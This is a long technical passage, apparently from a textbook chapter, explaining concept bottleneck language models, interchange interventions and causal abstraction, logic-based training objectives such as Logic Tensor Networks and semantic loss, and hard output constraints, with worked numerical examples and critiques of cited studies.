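Labelling concepts by hand for hundreds of thousands of texts would be expensive. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) automated the labelling. For each class in a dataset, such as negative reviews, they asked ChatGPT for relevant concepts. A smaller model then scored how closely each text matched each concept, and these scores became the training targets for the bottleneck. A final layer predicts the class from a weighted sum of a few concepts.

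The initial models were up to about 5 points less accurate than ordinary ones. To close the gap, the researchers set a concept's target to zero whenever the concept belonged to a different class from the text. This raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average, but it also made the targets depend on the text's correct class. For instance, "amazing flavors" gets a target of zero in a negative review, even if the review praises the food.

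In one test, researchers removed the concept "overpriced" from a model that classifies Yelp reviews. This changed the model's classification of 2,726 reviews from negative to positive. One of these reviews praised the lobster tails but complained about the price. A separate language model identified complaints about overpricing in 79 percent of the 2,726 reviews. It may have missed such complaints in the other 21 percent, or the concept may have also carried information about other complaints.

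Generating text is harder, because no short list of concepts determines the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added a second layer of unlabelled units beside the bottleneck in Llama 3 8B, an open language model. The model could then easily bypass the concepts by relying on the unlabelled units. To prevent this, they used adversarial training, in which they trained a classifier to predict the concept from the unlabelled units while training those units to make the classifier's predictions uninformative.

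To steer the model, they set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, let the model write 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and used another classifier to check whether the text was about the chosen concept. The table shows how often the text matched the concept, along with the accuracy of the separate classification models, which used a smaller network called RoBERTa. The last column shows the result of choosing a class at random.

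| Dataset | Classification: bottleneck | Classification: ordinary | Steering: with adversarial training | Steering: without | Steering: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (2 sentiments) | 94.1% | 94.6% | 82% | 57% | 50% |
| Yelp (2 sentiments) | 98.1% | 97.8% | 95% | 69% | 50% |
| AG News (4 topics) | 94.5% | 95.1% | 85% | 52% | 25% |
| DBpedia (14 categories) | 99.3% | 99.2% | 76% | 21% | 7% |

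Steering depends on keeping concept information out of the unlabelled units. The concepts here were just the datasets' classes, so each model had between 2 and 14. The results include no comparison with asking for a topic in a prompt, which was the best way of steering in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with one unit that makes its responses harmless and another that makes them toxic, so anyone who can edit the units can steer it in either direction. Steering it worked 91 percent of the time.

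In August 2026 the company Guide Labs described a much larger model of this kind, Steerling-8B, with more than 33,000 named concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, report that its average benchmark performance was within about 10 percent of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Just before the model chooses a word, it splits its activations h into three parts:

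h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each word's score is a weighted sum of h, so it also splits into three parts that add up exactly. The remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the parts would add up even if the concepts were meaningless. The exact sum therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful, although Madsen and colleagues present it as a guarantee. The important quantity is the share of the score that comes from the named concepts, but the paper's measure of it also includes the unnamed ones. If the named concepts, unnamed concepts and remainder contribute 3, 1.5 and 0.5 to a word's score, the measure gives 4.5/5, or 90 percent, although the named concepts contribute only 60 percent.

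Several parts of the training discourage leakage. The model often receives the true concepts in place of its own predictions, especially early in training. A penalty reduces the correlation between the named and unnamed parts, though it captures only linear relationships. Training also drops the unnamed part at random so the model can't depend on it.

Adding a concept's direction to the activations at several layers steers Steerling-8B towards that concept. When Madsen and colleagues tried to suppress the concept "academic and commercial publishing" by subtracting it from the word scores, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because their weights pointed the opposite way. They now lower only the scores of words associated with the concept, and they adjust the strength for each concept so that the largest effect on any word is the same across concepts. *When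 is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that, for every ordinary language model and steering method it tested, steering succeeded more often as the strength increased and then less often as the model overshot.

### Interchange interventions

A bottleneck fixes in advance where each concept is, but in an ordinary network the location is a hypothesis that needs testing. Geiger and colleagues developed a test in a series of papers that began with *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). They write the hypothesis as a small algorithm and check whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activity in the network.

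Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes a + b, stores the result in a certain group of units, and then adds c. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activity of the chosen units, which should represent 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activity of those units with the recorded activity. Let the later layers recompute.
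4. Make the same change in the algorithm, which gives 9 + 3 = 12, and compare the results.

If the network outputs 12, the prediction holds. Step 3, the interchange intervention, doesn't require us to know what activity stands for "9", because that activity comes from the network itself.

One success proves little. With these inputs, the network would also output 12 if the units stored a + c or b + c. A second source input, (4, 7, 9), separates the possibilities:

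| What the units store | Output with activity from (4, 5, 6) | Output with activity from (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network gives the predicted output. If it is 1 across all possible pairs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for interventions of this kind. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory and uses lower values to measure how closely the algorithm approximates the network. The accuracy needs a baseline for comparison, since guessing between two equally likely answers already gives 0.5.

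*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that performs its task perfectly but fails the test. The test can detect failures that fidelity does not, because fidelity compares outputs only on unedited inputs.

The same paper deals with variables that are spread over several units. Suppose two units of the adding network store

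u = 2(a + b) + c

v = (a + b) − 2c

and the output is (3u − v)/5, which equals a + b + c. The activations are (9, −3) for the input (1, 2, 3) and (24, −3) for (4, 5, 6). Replacing u alone gives 15, and replacing v alone gives 6, so neither unit stores a + b. But the combination (2u + v)/5 always equals a + b, and (u − 2v)/5 always equals c. If we take the first combination from (4, 5, 6) and keep the second from (1, 2, 3), the activations become (21, 3), and the output is 12 as predicted.

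The rule that translates activations into such combinations is called an alignment map. Distributed alignment search keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to look for a map that makes the network's outputs after interchanges match the algorithm's. (Researchers can also train the weights on the same objective, as in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021).) The search normally allows only linear maps, which use weighted sums like the ones above.

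### Whether any network can match any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map need not be linear, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, every layer can produce every output, and the network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

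The adding network roughly illustrates why. Each input produces different activations, so a complicated enough map can recover a, b and c from them. After an interchange, the map can compute the answer the algorithm would give and produce activations that make the later layers output it. The map has then done the addition itself, so its success is not evidence of whether the network ever computed a + b.

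Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". They tested the hypothesis that the model records whether the first or second name reappears as the subject, then outputs the other name. With flexible non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent even in untrained models with random weights. It was also high in the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

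In a second task, a small network judged whether two pairs of items matched, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the intermediate comparisons seemed easy to find in the first layers and hard to find in the third, but with non-linear maps they could be found almost perfectly in every layer. Conclusions about where a network stores something can therefore depend on the map used to look for it.

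One reply is to allow only linear maps, and the Pythia results give this some support. In the largest model tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only after full training, whereas the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly throughout. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Small networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations, so the assumption could fail elsewhere. The paper connects this to the more general question of which operations on a network should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm.

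Another reply is that the proof only shows that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues concede that it amounts to extreme overfitting and doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that the map would work on new inputs. Their experiments weaken this reply because they measured accuracy on examples not used to train the maps. But those examples followed the same patterns as the training data, so new kinds of sentences would be a harder test.

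A sensible precaution is to run the same search on a network with random weights. If the accuracy is just as high, it comes from the map rather than from anything the network has learned. Sutter and colleagues note that the same difficulty arose years ago with probes, where a powerful enough probe can learn a concept that the network doesn't represent, and that researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

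### Activity that no input produces

Even a linear map can mislead, because an interchange combines activity from two different runs. Suppose the adding network accepts only single digits. It stores s = a + b, along with separate copies of a and c, and its output is

s + c + max(0, s − a − 9)

On real inputs, s − a equals b, which is at most 9, so the last term is always zero and the network adds perfectly. If we insert s = 15 from the run on (7, 8, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3), the algorithm predicts 15 + 3 = 18, but the network outputs 15 + 3 + 5 = 23. The activations now imply that a is 1 and b is 14, which no input could produce. The test therefore rejects the true hypothesis that the network stores a + b.

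The reverse error is more worrying. Suppose one unit of D, d, is 1 for late payers and −1 for everyone else, but no later layer uses it. Another unit, m, affects the decision but is 0 for every application. Late payments therefore don't influence the decision through either unit. An alignment search could still choose their average, (d + m)/2, and leave half their difference, (d − m)/2, unchanged.

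For a late payer, d = 1 and m = 0, so the average and the half-difference are both 0.5. Someone with a clean record has an average of −0.5. Inserting that average into the late payer's run gives d = −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 and m = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. If the later layers add 3m to the log-odds of default, the predicted risk falls, as it would if D stored late payments here and used them. But the intervention created this effect by activating m, a unit that real applications never activate.

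Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work by Makelov and colleagues on "interpretability illusions" in such methods, as well as responses that dispute some of the criticism. In this example, swapping each unit separately would expose the problem, because d has no effect and m is the same in both runs. With thousands of units, comparing the edited activations with real ones is more practical. Laguna and colleagues examined how their corrections changed the distribution of activations, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did the same for corrected bottlenecks. Laguna's method also penalises large changes, but even a small change can give a result that no application could produce, as when m moved from 0 to −1.

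## Adding a rule to the training objective

To correct a mistake in all similar cases instead of just one, we have to retrain the network. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez do this with the same formulas they use for queries. If the network gives a low truth value to a formula that the user wants to be true, the user adds the formula to the knowledge base and adjusts the weights until its truth value rises.

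### From a query to a training signal

LTN can treat the labels in the data as formulas too. For the loan classifier, the knowledge base might begin with two: everyone who defaulted is high-risk, and everyone who repaid is not. Suppose these have truth values of 0.90 and 0.85. The loan officer then adds an exemption for late payers with a stable income:

LatePayments(x) ∧ StableIncome(x) → ¬HighRisk(x)

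Its truth value is only 0.40. LTN combines the truth values of all the formulas in the knowledge base K into a single number, Sat(K), and training looks for the weights θ that make it as large as possible:

θ* = argmax Sat(K)

If Sat(K) is a plain average, it is 0.72 here, and the loss is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. The network computes every predicate, so the truth values change smoothly with the weights, and training can reduce this loss in small steps like any other.

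Wagner and d'Avila Garcez place this training inside a loop that the user controls:

1. Train the network on the initial knowledge base and save the weights.
2. The user writes queries, and LTN calculates their truth values.
3. If a query's truth value is below a threshold t, which the user has chosen, add the query to a list of new rules.
4. Apply a separate explanation method to look for unwanted behaviour that no query covered, and write rules against it. They use Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction.
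5. If there are new rules, add them to the knowledge base and train again, starting from the saved weights.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the user is satisfied.

Training starts from the saved weights, so the network doesn't have to relearn the whole task, but nothing in the loop guarantees that it will retain what it learned before.

The threshold works only for queries that describe what the user wants. If "late payers are high-risk" has a truth value of 0.95 and the officer thinks the rule is too harsh, step 3 does nothing, and the officer must write the exemption as a separate query. Irrelevant cases can also raise a rule's truth value above the threshold even when the network does badly on the relevant ones. With t = 0.95, the loop would leave out the earlier zebra rule because 98 pictures of cars raised its truth value to 0.97.

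The loop also adds rules without removing any. Suppose the knowledge base already contains "late payers are high-risk" when the officer adds the exemption. For an applicant who clearly has both late payments and a stable income, the old rule has the value h and the new one 1 − h, where h is the applicant's HighRisk score. Their average is 0.5 whatever h is, so the two rules cancel out. For the exemption to have an effect, the officer has to restrict the old rule to applicants without a stable income.

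### The quagga

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez tried revising GoogLeNet using a picture of a quagga, an extinct relative of the zebra with a brown striped coat. The network classified it as a zebra. They imagined a user who disagreed and trained two more probes, for "black and white" and "colourful". They then added the stricter rule from their earlier query, that a striped, horse-like animal is not a zebra if it is not black and white.

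Five training iterations raised the rule's truth value from 0.09 to 0.94. The quagga picture then had a zebra score of 0.08, but its value for "horse-like and striped" was still 0.97. The network therefore still detected the stripes but no longer classified the quagga as a zebra.

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez do not report the network's accuracy after retraining, its scores for ordinary zebras, or any effect on the other ImageNet classes. The zebra scores matter most, because a network that never classified anything as a zebra would satisfy the new rule perfectly. The rule doesn't penalize this, since real zebras are black and white and so don't meet its condition. Only the original labels could keep the network recognizing real zebras, and Wagner and d'Avila Garcez don't say whether they used these labels in retraining. They also don't specify which layers changed or how the retrained network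 classified the quagga.

### Two ways to satisfy a rule

A network can satisfy "if A then B" by accepting B or by no longer seeing A. LTN's formula for "if" is 1 − u + uv, where u and v are the truth values of the condition and the conclusion. Its slopes show how fast the truth value changes with each:

slope for the condition = −(1 − v)

slope for the conclusion = u

Suppose the condition has a value of 0.9 and the conclusion 0.1. The rule's truth value is then 0.19, and its slope is −0.9 with respect to the condition and +0.9 with respect to the conclusion. Training therefore pushes as hard to lower the condition as to raise the conclusion. For a quagga with these values, training would push the network as hard to stop recognizing a brown striped horse as to stop recognizing a zebra.

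If training can move u and v directly, each small step lowers u in proportion to 1 − v and lowers 1 − v in proportion to u, which keeps u² − (1 − v)² constant. When u starts at 0.9 and v at 0.1, this constant is 0, so u falls to 0 as v rises to 1. The rule is then completely true of the animal, but the network no longer recognises it as striped, brown and horse-like. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) gives a milder case, in which an object starts with 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black". Training on "all ravens are black" could end with 1 for "black" and only about 0.3 for "raven".

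A real network changes weights that many cases share, so it won't follow these paths exactly. But the formula still doesn't identify which half of the rule the network got wrong. When a network classifies something as a raven that isn't black, it may have got the colour, the species or both wrong, or the input may show one of the rare white ravens. A user who wants to correct the conclusion usually knows which half is wrong. We can then train only the layers after the one the probes read, which keeps the probes' values fixed. If the conclusion comes from a later layer, the rule's gradient then acts only on the conclusion.

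### Choosing the formulas

Fuzzy logic, which allows truth values between 0 and 1, has several formulas for "if". All of them match ordinary logic when the values are exactly 0 or 1, but they train a network differently. Van Krieken and colleagues compared them on handwritten digits, with labels for only 1 percent of the images. The network learned from the unlabelled images through rules such as "if x is a zero and y is the same digit, then y is a zero". Without rules, the network was 95.2 percent accurate.

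The table gives the slopes of five formulas for two cases. In the first, the condition is 0.9 and the conclusion 0.2, so the network breaks the rule. In the second, the condition is 0.1 and the conclusion 0, so the rule hardly applies. Each pair lists the slope for the condition, then the slope for the conclusion.

| Truth value of "if A then B" | Rule broken (0.9, 0.2) | Rule hardly applies (0.1, 0) | Accuracy on digits |
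|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − u + uv | −0.8, +0.9 | −1, +0.1 | 96.3% |
| The larger of 1 − u and v | 0, +1 | −1, 0 | 95.7% |
| 1 − u + v, up to a maximum of 1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | 96.0% |
| v/u, or 1 if v is at least u | −0.25, +1.1 | 0, +10 | 93.6% |
| v, or 1 if v is at least u | 0, +1 | 0, +1 | 90.5% |

The last two formulas made the network worse than having no rules. Both push hard for the conclusion when the condition is almost certainly false, like insisting that an object is black because there is a 10 percent chance it is a raven. The fifth formula differs from the third only in that it never lowers the condition, and it scored 5.5 percentage points lower, so switching off the push on the condition is not a general solution. When a network learns from unlabelled images, most pairs of images don't meet a rule's condition, so lowering it is usually right, but the situation is different when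 a user corrects a particular conclusion.

The formula for "for all" matters at least as much. Taking the lowest truth value trains the network on one case at a time, and that case may be a genuine exception to the rule, such as a raven covered in red paint. Another standard formula adds up how far each case's truth value falls below 1 and subtracts the total from 1, with a minimum result of zero. With ten cases, this formula gives a training signal for only about one in 3.6 million (1/10!) of the possible combinations of truth values, because the result stays at zero whenever the total shortfall is 1 or more.

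LTN's formula avoids both problems, but the choice of p affects which cases produce the strongest push. With p = 1, the push to lower the condition is 0.99 for the car from the zebra query and 0.92 for the exceptional animal, so the stronger push comes from a picture that already satisfies the rule. With p = 2, LTN multiplies each push by the case's shortfall and by a factor common to all cases. The shortfall is 0.02 for the car and 0.89 for the animal, so the animal's push is now about 42 times as strong as the car's.

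Van Krieken and colleagues got their best results, up to 98.0 percent accuracy, by combining formulas that together no longer obey the usual laws of logic. They note that methods without rules had reached 98.9 percent with only 100 labelled digits. Their experiments are therefore better evidence about which formulas to avoid than about the value of rules for recognising digits.

### When the rules outweigh the labels

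A knowledge base with many rules can also outweigh the data. Suppose the bank has the two formulas for its labels and 18 rules, each exempting some kind of applicant from being high-risk. A useless network that calls everybody low-risk satisfies all the rules and one of the label formulas, so its average truth value is 19/20, or 0.95. A network that classifies every past applicant correctly but satisfies the rules only to a degree of 0.9 scores (2 + 18 × 0.9)/20 = 0.91, so training would favor the useless network.

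De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026) report a collapse of this kind in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*. They predict the outcome of a process, such as the treatment of sepsis patients in a hospital, from a log of its steps. Their rules concern the order of steps, the time between them, and details of the case. The table shows their results for sepsis with an LSTM, a type of network designed for sequences. In the second test, 32 percent of cases follow the rules, compared with 4 percent in the training data.

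| Training method | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, test with more rule-following cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, no rules | 88.7% | 81.5% |
| LTN, labels only | 82.6% | not given |
| LTN, labels and rules with no weighting | 21.4% | 39.9% |
| LTN, weighted and pruned rules | 89.4% | 91.5% |

De Santis and colleagues attribute the collapse to the network's satisfying rules vacuously instead of learning to predict. Their remedy has two stages. In the first, the labels together get a weight of 0.8 and the rules 0.2. With these weights, the useless lender above would score 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.60, and the good one 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. After five passes through the data, they give each rule a score

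g = mean truth value × e^(−λ × variance)

and drop the rules below a chosen cut-off. A rule with a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.01 scores 0.89 when λ = 1, while one with a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.2 scores 0.49. In the second stage, they train for another 50 passes with the remaining rules.

Training with rules improved on ordinary training by less than one point on the ordinary test and by ten points on a second test with extra cases. Rules helped most where the data contained few examples of the behaviour they describe. However, De Santis and colleagues chose the extra cases because those cases satisfied the rules, which favours a network trained on those rules.

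The pruning score would be a poor choice for the loan officer. It removes rules that the network still violates after the first stage, and a correction that goes against the data is likely to be one of them. It also keeps rules that never apply, since these have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0. Pruning makes sense when rules are meant to improve predictions, but adjusting the weights is safer for a correction that the user insists on.

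### Semantic loss

Another drawback of fuzzy formulas is that two ways of writing the same rule can train a network differently. Suppose A, B and C each have a truth value of 0.5. With the product formulas, "if A, then B and C" has a truth value of 0.625. The logically equivalent "if A then B, and if A then C" has a truth value of 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625.

The semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids this by treating the network's outputs as probabilities. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule:

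loss = −ln P(rule holds)

As in DeepSWIP, we find this probability by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of true and false that satisfy the rule. Suppose a network must assign an application to exactly one of three categories and gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Three combinations satisfy the rule:

| Category chosen | Probability |
|---|---|
| First only | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 |
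| Second only | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054 |
| Third only | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.014 |

The total is 0.572, so the loss is −ln 0.572, or 0.56. To reduce it, training raises the first probability and lowers the other two. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, the total would be 0.86 and the loss 0.15. The calculation doesn't use a label, so training can include unlabelled applications. However, the calculation doesn't show whether the first category is correct.

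Both versions of the rule about A, B and C have a probability of 0.625, because the same combinations satisfy them. But the semantic loss doesn't determine whether to change the condition or the conclusion. For a single "if A then B" with independent outputs, the probability is again 1 − u + uv. At u = 0.9 and v = 0.1, taking the logarithm changes the slopes from −0.9 and +0.9 to about −4.7 and +4.7, so they are still equal in size.

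Multiplying the probabilities treats the outputs as independent, which can distort what the network learns. Suppose the evidence supports the first two categories equally, so the network gives them 0.5 each and the third 0. The rule "exactly one" then has a probability of only 0.5, because the calculation allows for both categories being true or neither. The loss reaches zero only if the network gives one category a probability of 1 and the others 0, whether or not the evidence justifies it.

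The number of combinations doubles with each additional output, so a rule about 20 outputs has about a million. Software can often compile the rule into a circuit, a compact network of additions and multiplications that gives the exact total without listing every combination. Computing the total then takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, although for some rules the circuit is enormous.

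### Training a language model not to contradict itself

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) applied the semantic loss to language models in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*. When they asked the largest Llama 2 model whether an albatross is an organism and whether it is not an organism, the model answered "true" to both. They used the probability of an affirmative answer as the model's probability for the fact, and used rules such as "if an albatross is a bird, it can fly". The software compiles a rule and computes its loss in 2.5 milliseconds.

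They trained the smaller Llama 2 7B on facts that appear in the conditions of rules, and tested it on facts that appear only in conclusions. One version learned from a negation rule, which requires opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Another learned from implications, and a third from both. For comparison, they trained a version on labelled facts without rules.

| Training | Facts (F1) | Implications | Negation | Average of six measures | Perplexity |
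|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 52.3 |
| Labelled facts only | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 116.9 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 62.2 |
| Implications | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 67.2 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 62.2 |

F1 measures accuracy in a way that accounts for most of the statements being false. The next two columns give the share of cases in which the model obeyed the rule. For implications, the share counts only rules whose condition is true, so irrelevant cases don't inflate the score. The average includes three other measures of consistency.

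Training on implications alone made the model almost perfect at them, but it then gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99 percent of the time. Training on both the implication and negation rules gave the best overall result, though the model lost some accuracy on facts. A user who adds one rule should therefore also test the related rules that the training left out.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. When Calanzone and colleagues trained with both rules, perplexity rose by 19 percent, far less than with labelled facts alone. They still conclude that their method doesn't harm fluency. For Llama 3.1 8B, they report that training raised average consistency from 0.52 to 0.78 and left perplexity unchanged.

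The advantage of rules depended on how many facts were available. In one experiment, Macaw, a smaller question-answering model, was first trained only on the facts that appear in conditions. About 90 percent of the facts were false, and ordinary training taught the model to answer "false" to nearly everything. Its F1 on the conclusions was 0.01, compared with 0.98 when it was trained with the semantic loss. After training on 75 percent of all the facts, including conclusions, the model scored 0.99 with either method.

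The improvement also carried over only partly to new categories. After training on rules about six general categories, such as dogs and boats, Llama 2 was tested on 432 more specific ones. Its consistency rose from 0.41 to 0.80 on implications and from 0.26 to 0.42 on negation, but fell from 0.84 to 0.59 on reversed implications, such as "if it is not an animal, it is not a dog".

### Rules that the network cannot break

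A score of 0.82 on negation still means a contradiction in nearly one case in five. Fuzzy formulas and the semantic loss are soft constraints, which penalize violations during training but don't prevent them afterwards. A hard constraint is part of the system that produces the output. Chiatti and colleagues describe shield layers that give zero probability to any output that violates a rule, and mention similar methods that make a language model's text follow a given grammar.

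In the three-category example, such a layer can set the probability of every combination other than "exactly one" to zero, then divide the three permitted probabilities by their total, 0.572. This gives 0.88 for the first category, 0.09 for the second and 0.02 for the third. No input can make the network choose two categories or none. Semantic probabilistic layers, which Ahmed and colleagues introduced in 2022, do this within the network's output layer. They use circuits to represent both the rule and the probabilities, so the outputs needn't be independent. Training can run through the layer, so the network can learn to make good predictions that satisfy the rule.

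PiShield, a software package, instead adjusts the network's outputs so that they meet the requirements, which can be logical rules or linear inequalities. For example, if a network predicts a minimum repayment of $300 and a maximum of $250, PiShield could raise the maximum to $300. The two numbers would then be consistent, although both might still be wrong.

A hard constraint requires extra computation at every prediction, whereas a soft one adds none after training. A layer that computes probabilities must add up all the permitted combinations each time, and for complicated rules even the circuit may be too large. ConCoRD, a method that uses a solver at prediction time to make a language model's answers more consistent, took 3,669 seconds on a test by Calanzone and colleagues, compared with 2,405 for the same model trained with the semantic loss. ConCoRD doesn't guarantee full consistency,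 so a true hard constraint may take more or less time.

A mistake in a hard rule is also more serious than one in a soft rule, because the data can outweigh a soft rule. If a bank makes it impossible to classify anyone with a stable income as high-risk, no evidence about an applicant's debts can change the result.

Even a correct rule guarantees only that the outputs fit together. Suppose we turn the quagga rule into a hard constraint on a network that is certain it sees a striped, horse-like animal. The network gives "black and white" a probability of only 0.1, which is right for a quagga, but gives "zebra" 0.95. If we treat these outputs as independent, the layer calculates:

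| Combination | Before the constraint | After the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not black and white, zebra | 0.855 | 0 |
| Not black and white, not a zebra | 0.045 | 0.31 |
| Black and white, zebra | 0.095 | 0.66 |
| Black and white, not a zebra | 0.005 | 0.03 |

The most likely output is now a black and white zebra. The layer satisfied the rule by changing the network's correct answer, because the network was more confident in its wrong one. There were again two ways to satisfy the rule, and the layer doesn't guarantee the right one. Fixing the error requires training on examples that label brown striped animals as something other than zebras.

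### Soft rule, hard rule or more data

The choice depends on whether the rule has exceptions, whether the network perceives the concepts correctly, and how much data there is.

| Situation | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is usually right but has exceptions | Soft rule | The data can outweigh it in particular cases |
| The data contain few examples of the behaviour the rule describes | Soft rule, weighted against the labels | This is where rules improved predictions most |
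| The user wants to change a conclusion but keep the concepts | Soft rule, training only the layers after the concepts | The network cannot satisfy the rule by ceasing to see its condition |
| No violation is acceptable, and the rule concerns only outputs | Hard rule | Training alone leaves some violations |
| The output must have a fixed form, such as one category or a valid document | Hard rule | The form can be guaranteed even if the content is wrong |
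| The network misjudges a concept that the rule mentions | More labelled examples of that concept | A rule can make a wrong perception consistent but not correct |
| Labelled examples already cover the cases well | More data, or no change | Rules added little when most of the facts were in the training data |
| Nobody can state the rule without listing most of the cases | More data | The list of cases is itself a set of labelled examples |

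## Retraining from edited rules and from interventions

A logical rule in the loss usually supplements the labels. A person can also replace the labels by editing the rules extracted from a network and training a new network to imitate the edited version. Other methods train a network by specifying how its output must change when someone alters an input, an internal variable or a concept.

### A clinician edits an X-ray classifier

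Ngan and colleagues edited the rules of a network that detects pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They trained it on 400 chest X-rays, half of them healthy, and kept another 80 for validation. They used ERIC to extract rules about five of the 512 kernels in its last convolutional layer.

To name the kernels, they trained a second network to find nine anatomical regions in an X-ray. A kernel got a region's name if its active area closely overlapped that region in most of the training images, and only 99 kernels qualified. Of the five kernels in the rules, one matched the upper mediastinum (the middle of the chest above the heart), one matched the outline of the heart, two matched the right collarbone, and one had no clear match.

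A clinician discarded the collarbone kernels and the unnamed one as irrelevant, and added a kernel for each hilum, the area where airways and blood vessels enter a lung. One of the resulting rules was

¬UpperMediastinum ∧ LeftHilum ∧ ¬RightHilum → Effusion

Both hilum kernels are usually more active in healthy patients, so this rule may describe fluid on the right side only.

The researchers then used distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Its general loss is

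α × (error against the true labels) + (1 − α) × (difference from the teacher)

They set α to 0 and used the edited rules as the teacher. The student therefore had to give the rules' answer for every training image, even when that answer was wrong.

The edited rules were 94.8 percent accurate, compared with 96.2 percent for the original network and 94.5 percent for the extracted rules. The headline figure, for a student almost 90 percent smaller, is 93.8 percent. These figures don't all come from the same images. An appendix gives the 94.8 percent as training accuracy. The 94.5 percent must also come from the training set, because accuracy on the 80 validation images changes in steps of 1.25 points and can't equal 94.5 percent. Of the 400 training images, the extracted rules classified about 378 correctly and the edited rules about 379. The network's 96.2 percent would fit either set.

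The smallest student, with four kernels in its last convolutional layer, scored 93.8 percent in training and 92.5 percent in validation. A full-size student reached 93.8 percent in validation, or 75 of 80 images. If the network's score is also for validation, it got 77 right, two more than the full-size student. With so few images, that student's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 86 to 97 percent.

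These results support the conclusion that the clinician could replace three of the five kernels without making the rules less accurate, but they give little evidence that the student learned the clinician's concepts. The two sets of rules made 22 and 21 mistakes on the training images, so they disagreed on at most 43 of the 400. The edit could affect the student only through those changed answers, and the student could reproduce them using any pattern in the image, including the collarbones that the clinician had rejected.

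Another comparison in the appendix supports the same conclusion. A student trained to imitate only the upper mediastinum kernel scored 92.5 percent in validation, classifying one fewer image correctly than the student trained on the full set of edited rules. A student could therefore ignore both hila and do nearly as well.

Ngan and colleagues also tested a teacher limited to kernels for regions they considered less relevant. It was 54.8 percent accurate and its student 53.8 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. They took this as a sign that the student needs relevant knowledge from its teacher. But those regions were the collarbones and the costophrenic angles, the corners at the bottom of the lungs where doctors usually look for fluid first. They had also removed all the other kernels from a trained network, so the low score may reflect how the later layers behave when most of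 their input disappears, rather than a lack of information in those regions.

Testing whether the student uses the hila would require changing the hila, or the student's representation of them, and comparing the student's response with that of the rules. This comparison can also be part of training.

### Training on swaps

An interchange intervention tests whether some of a network's activity plays the role of a variable in an algorithm. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues turned this test into a training method called interchange intervention training. The researcher writes a symbolic causal model of the task and chooses which units should store each of its variables. Each training step copies the chosen units' activity from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base), and makes the same replacement in the causal model.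 It then adjusts the network's weights to bring its output closer to the causal model's.

For a variable V, the loss is

Σ Error(C(b, s, V), N(b, s, units for V))

The sum is over pairs of a base b and a source s. C is the causal model's output on b when V is set to the value it would have on s, and N is the network's output after the corresponding swap.

The paper illustrates this with a tiny network that computes "A and B", using 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two units, u = 0.45A + 0.05B and v = 0.05A + 0.5B, and it outputs "true" when u + v − 1 is above zero. This happens only when A and B are both 1, so the network is right on all four inputs. In the causal model, u should store A and v should store B.

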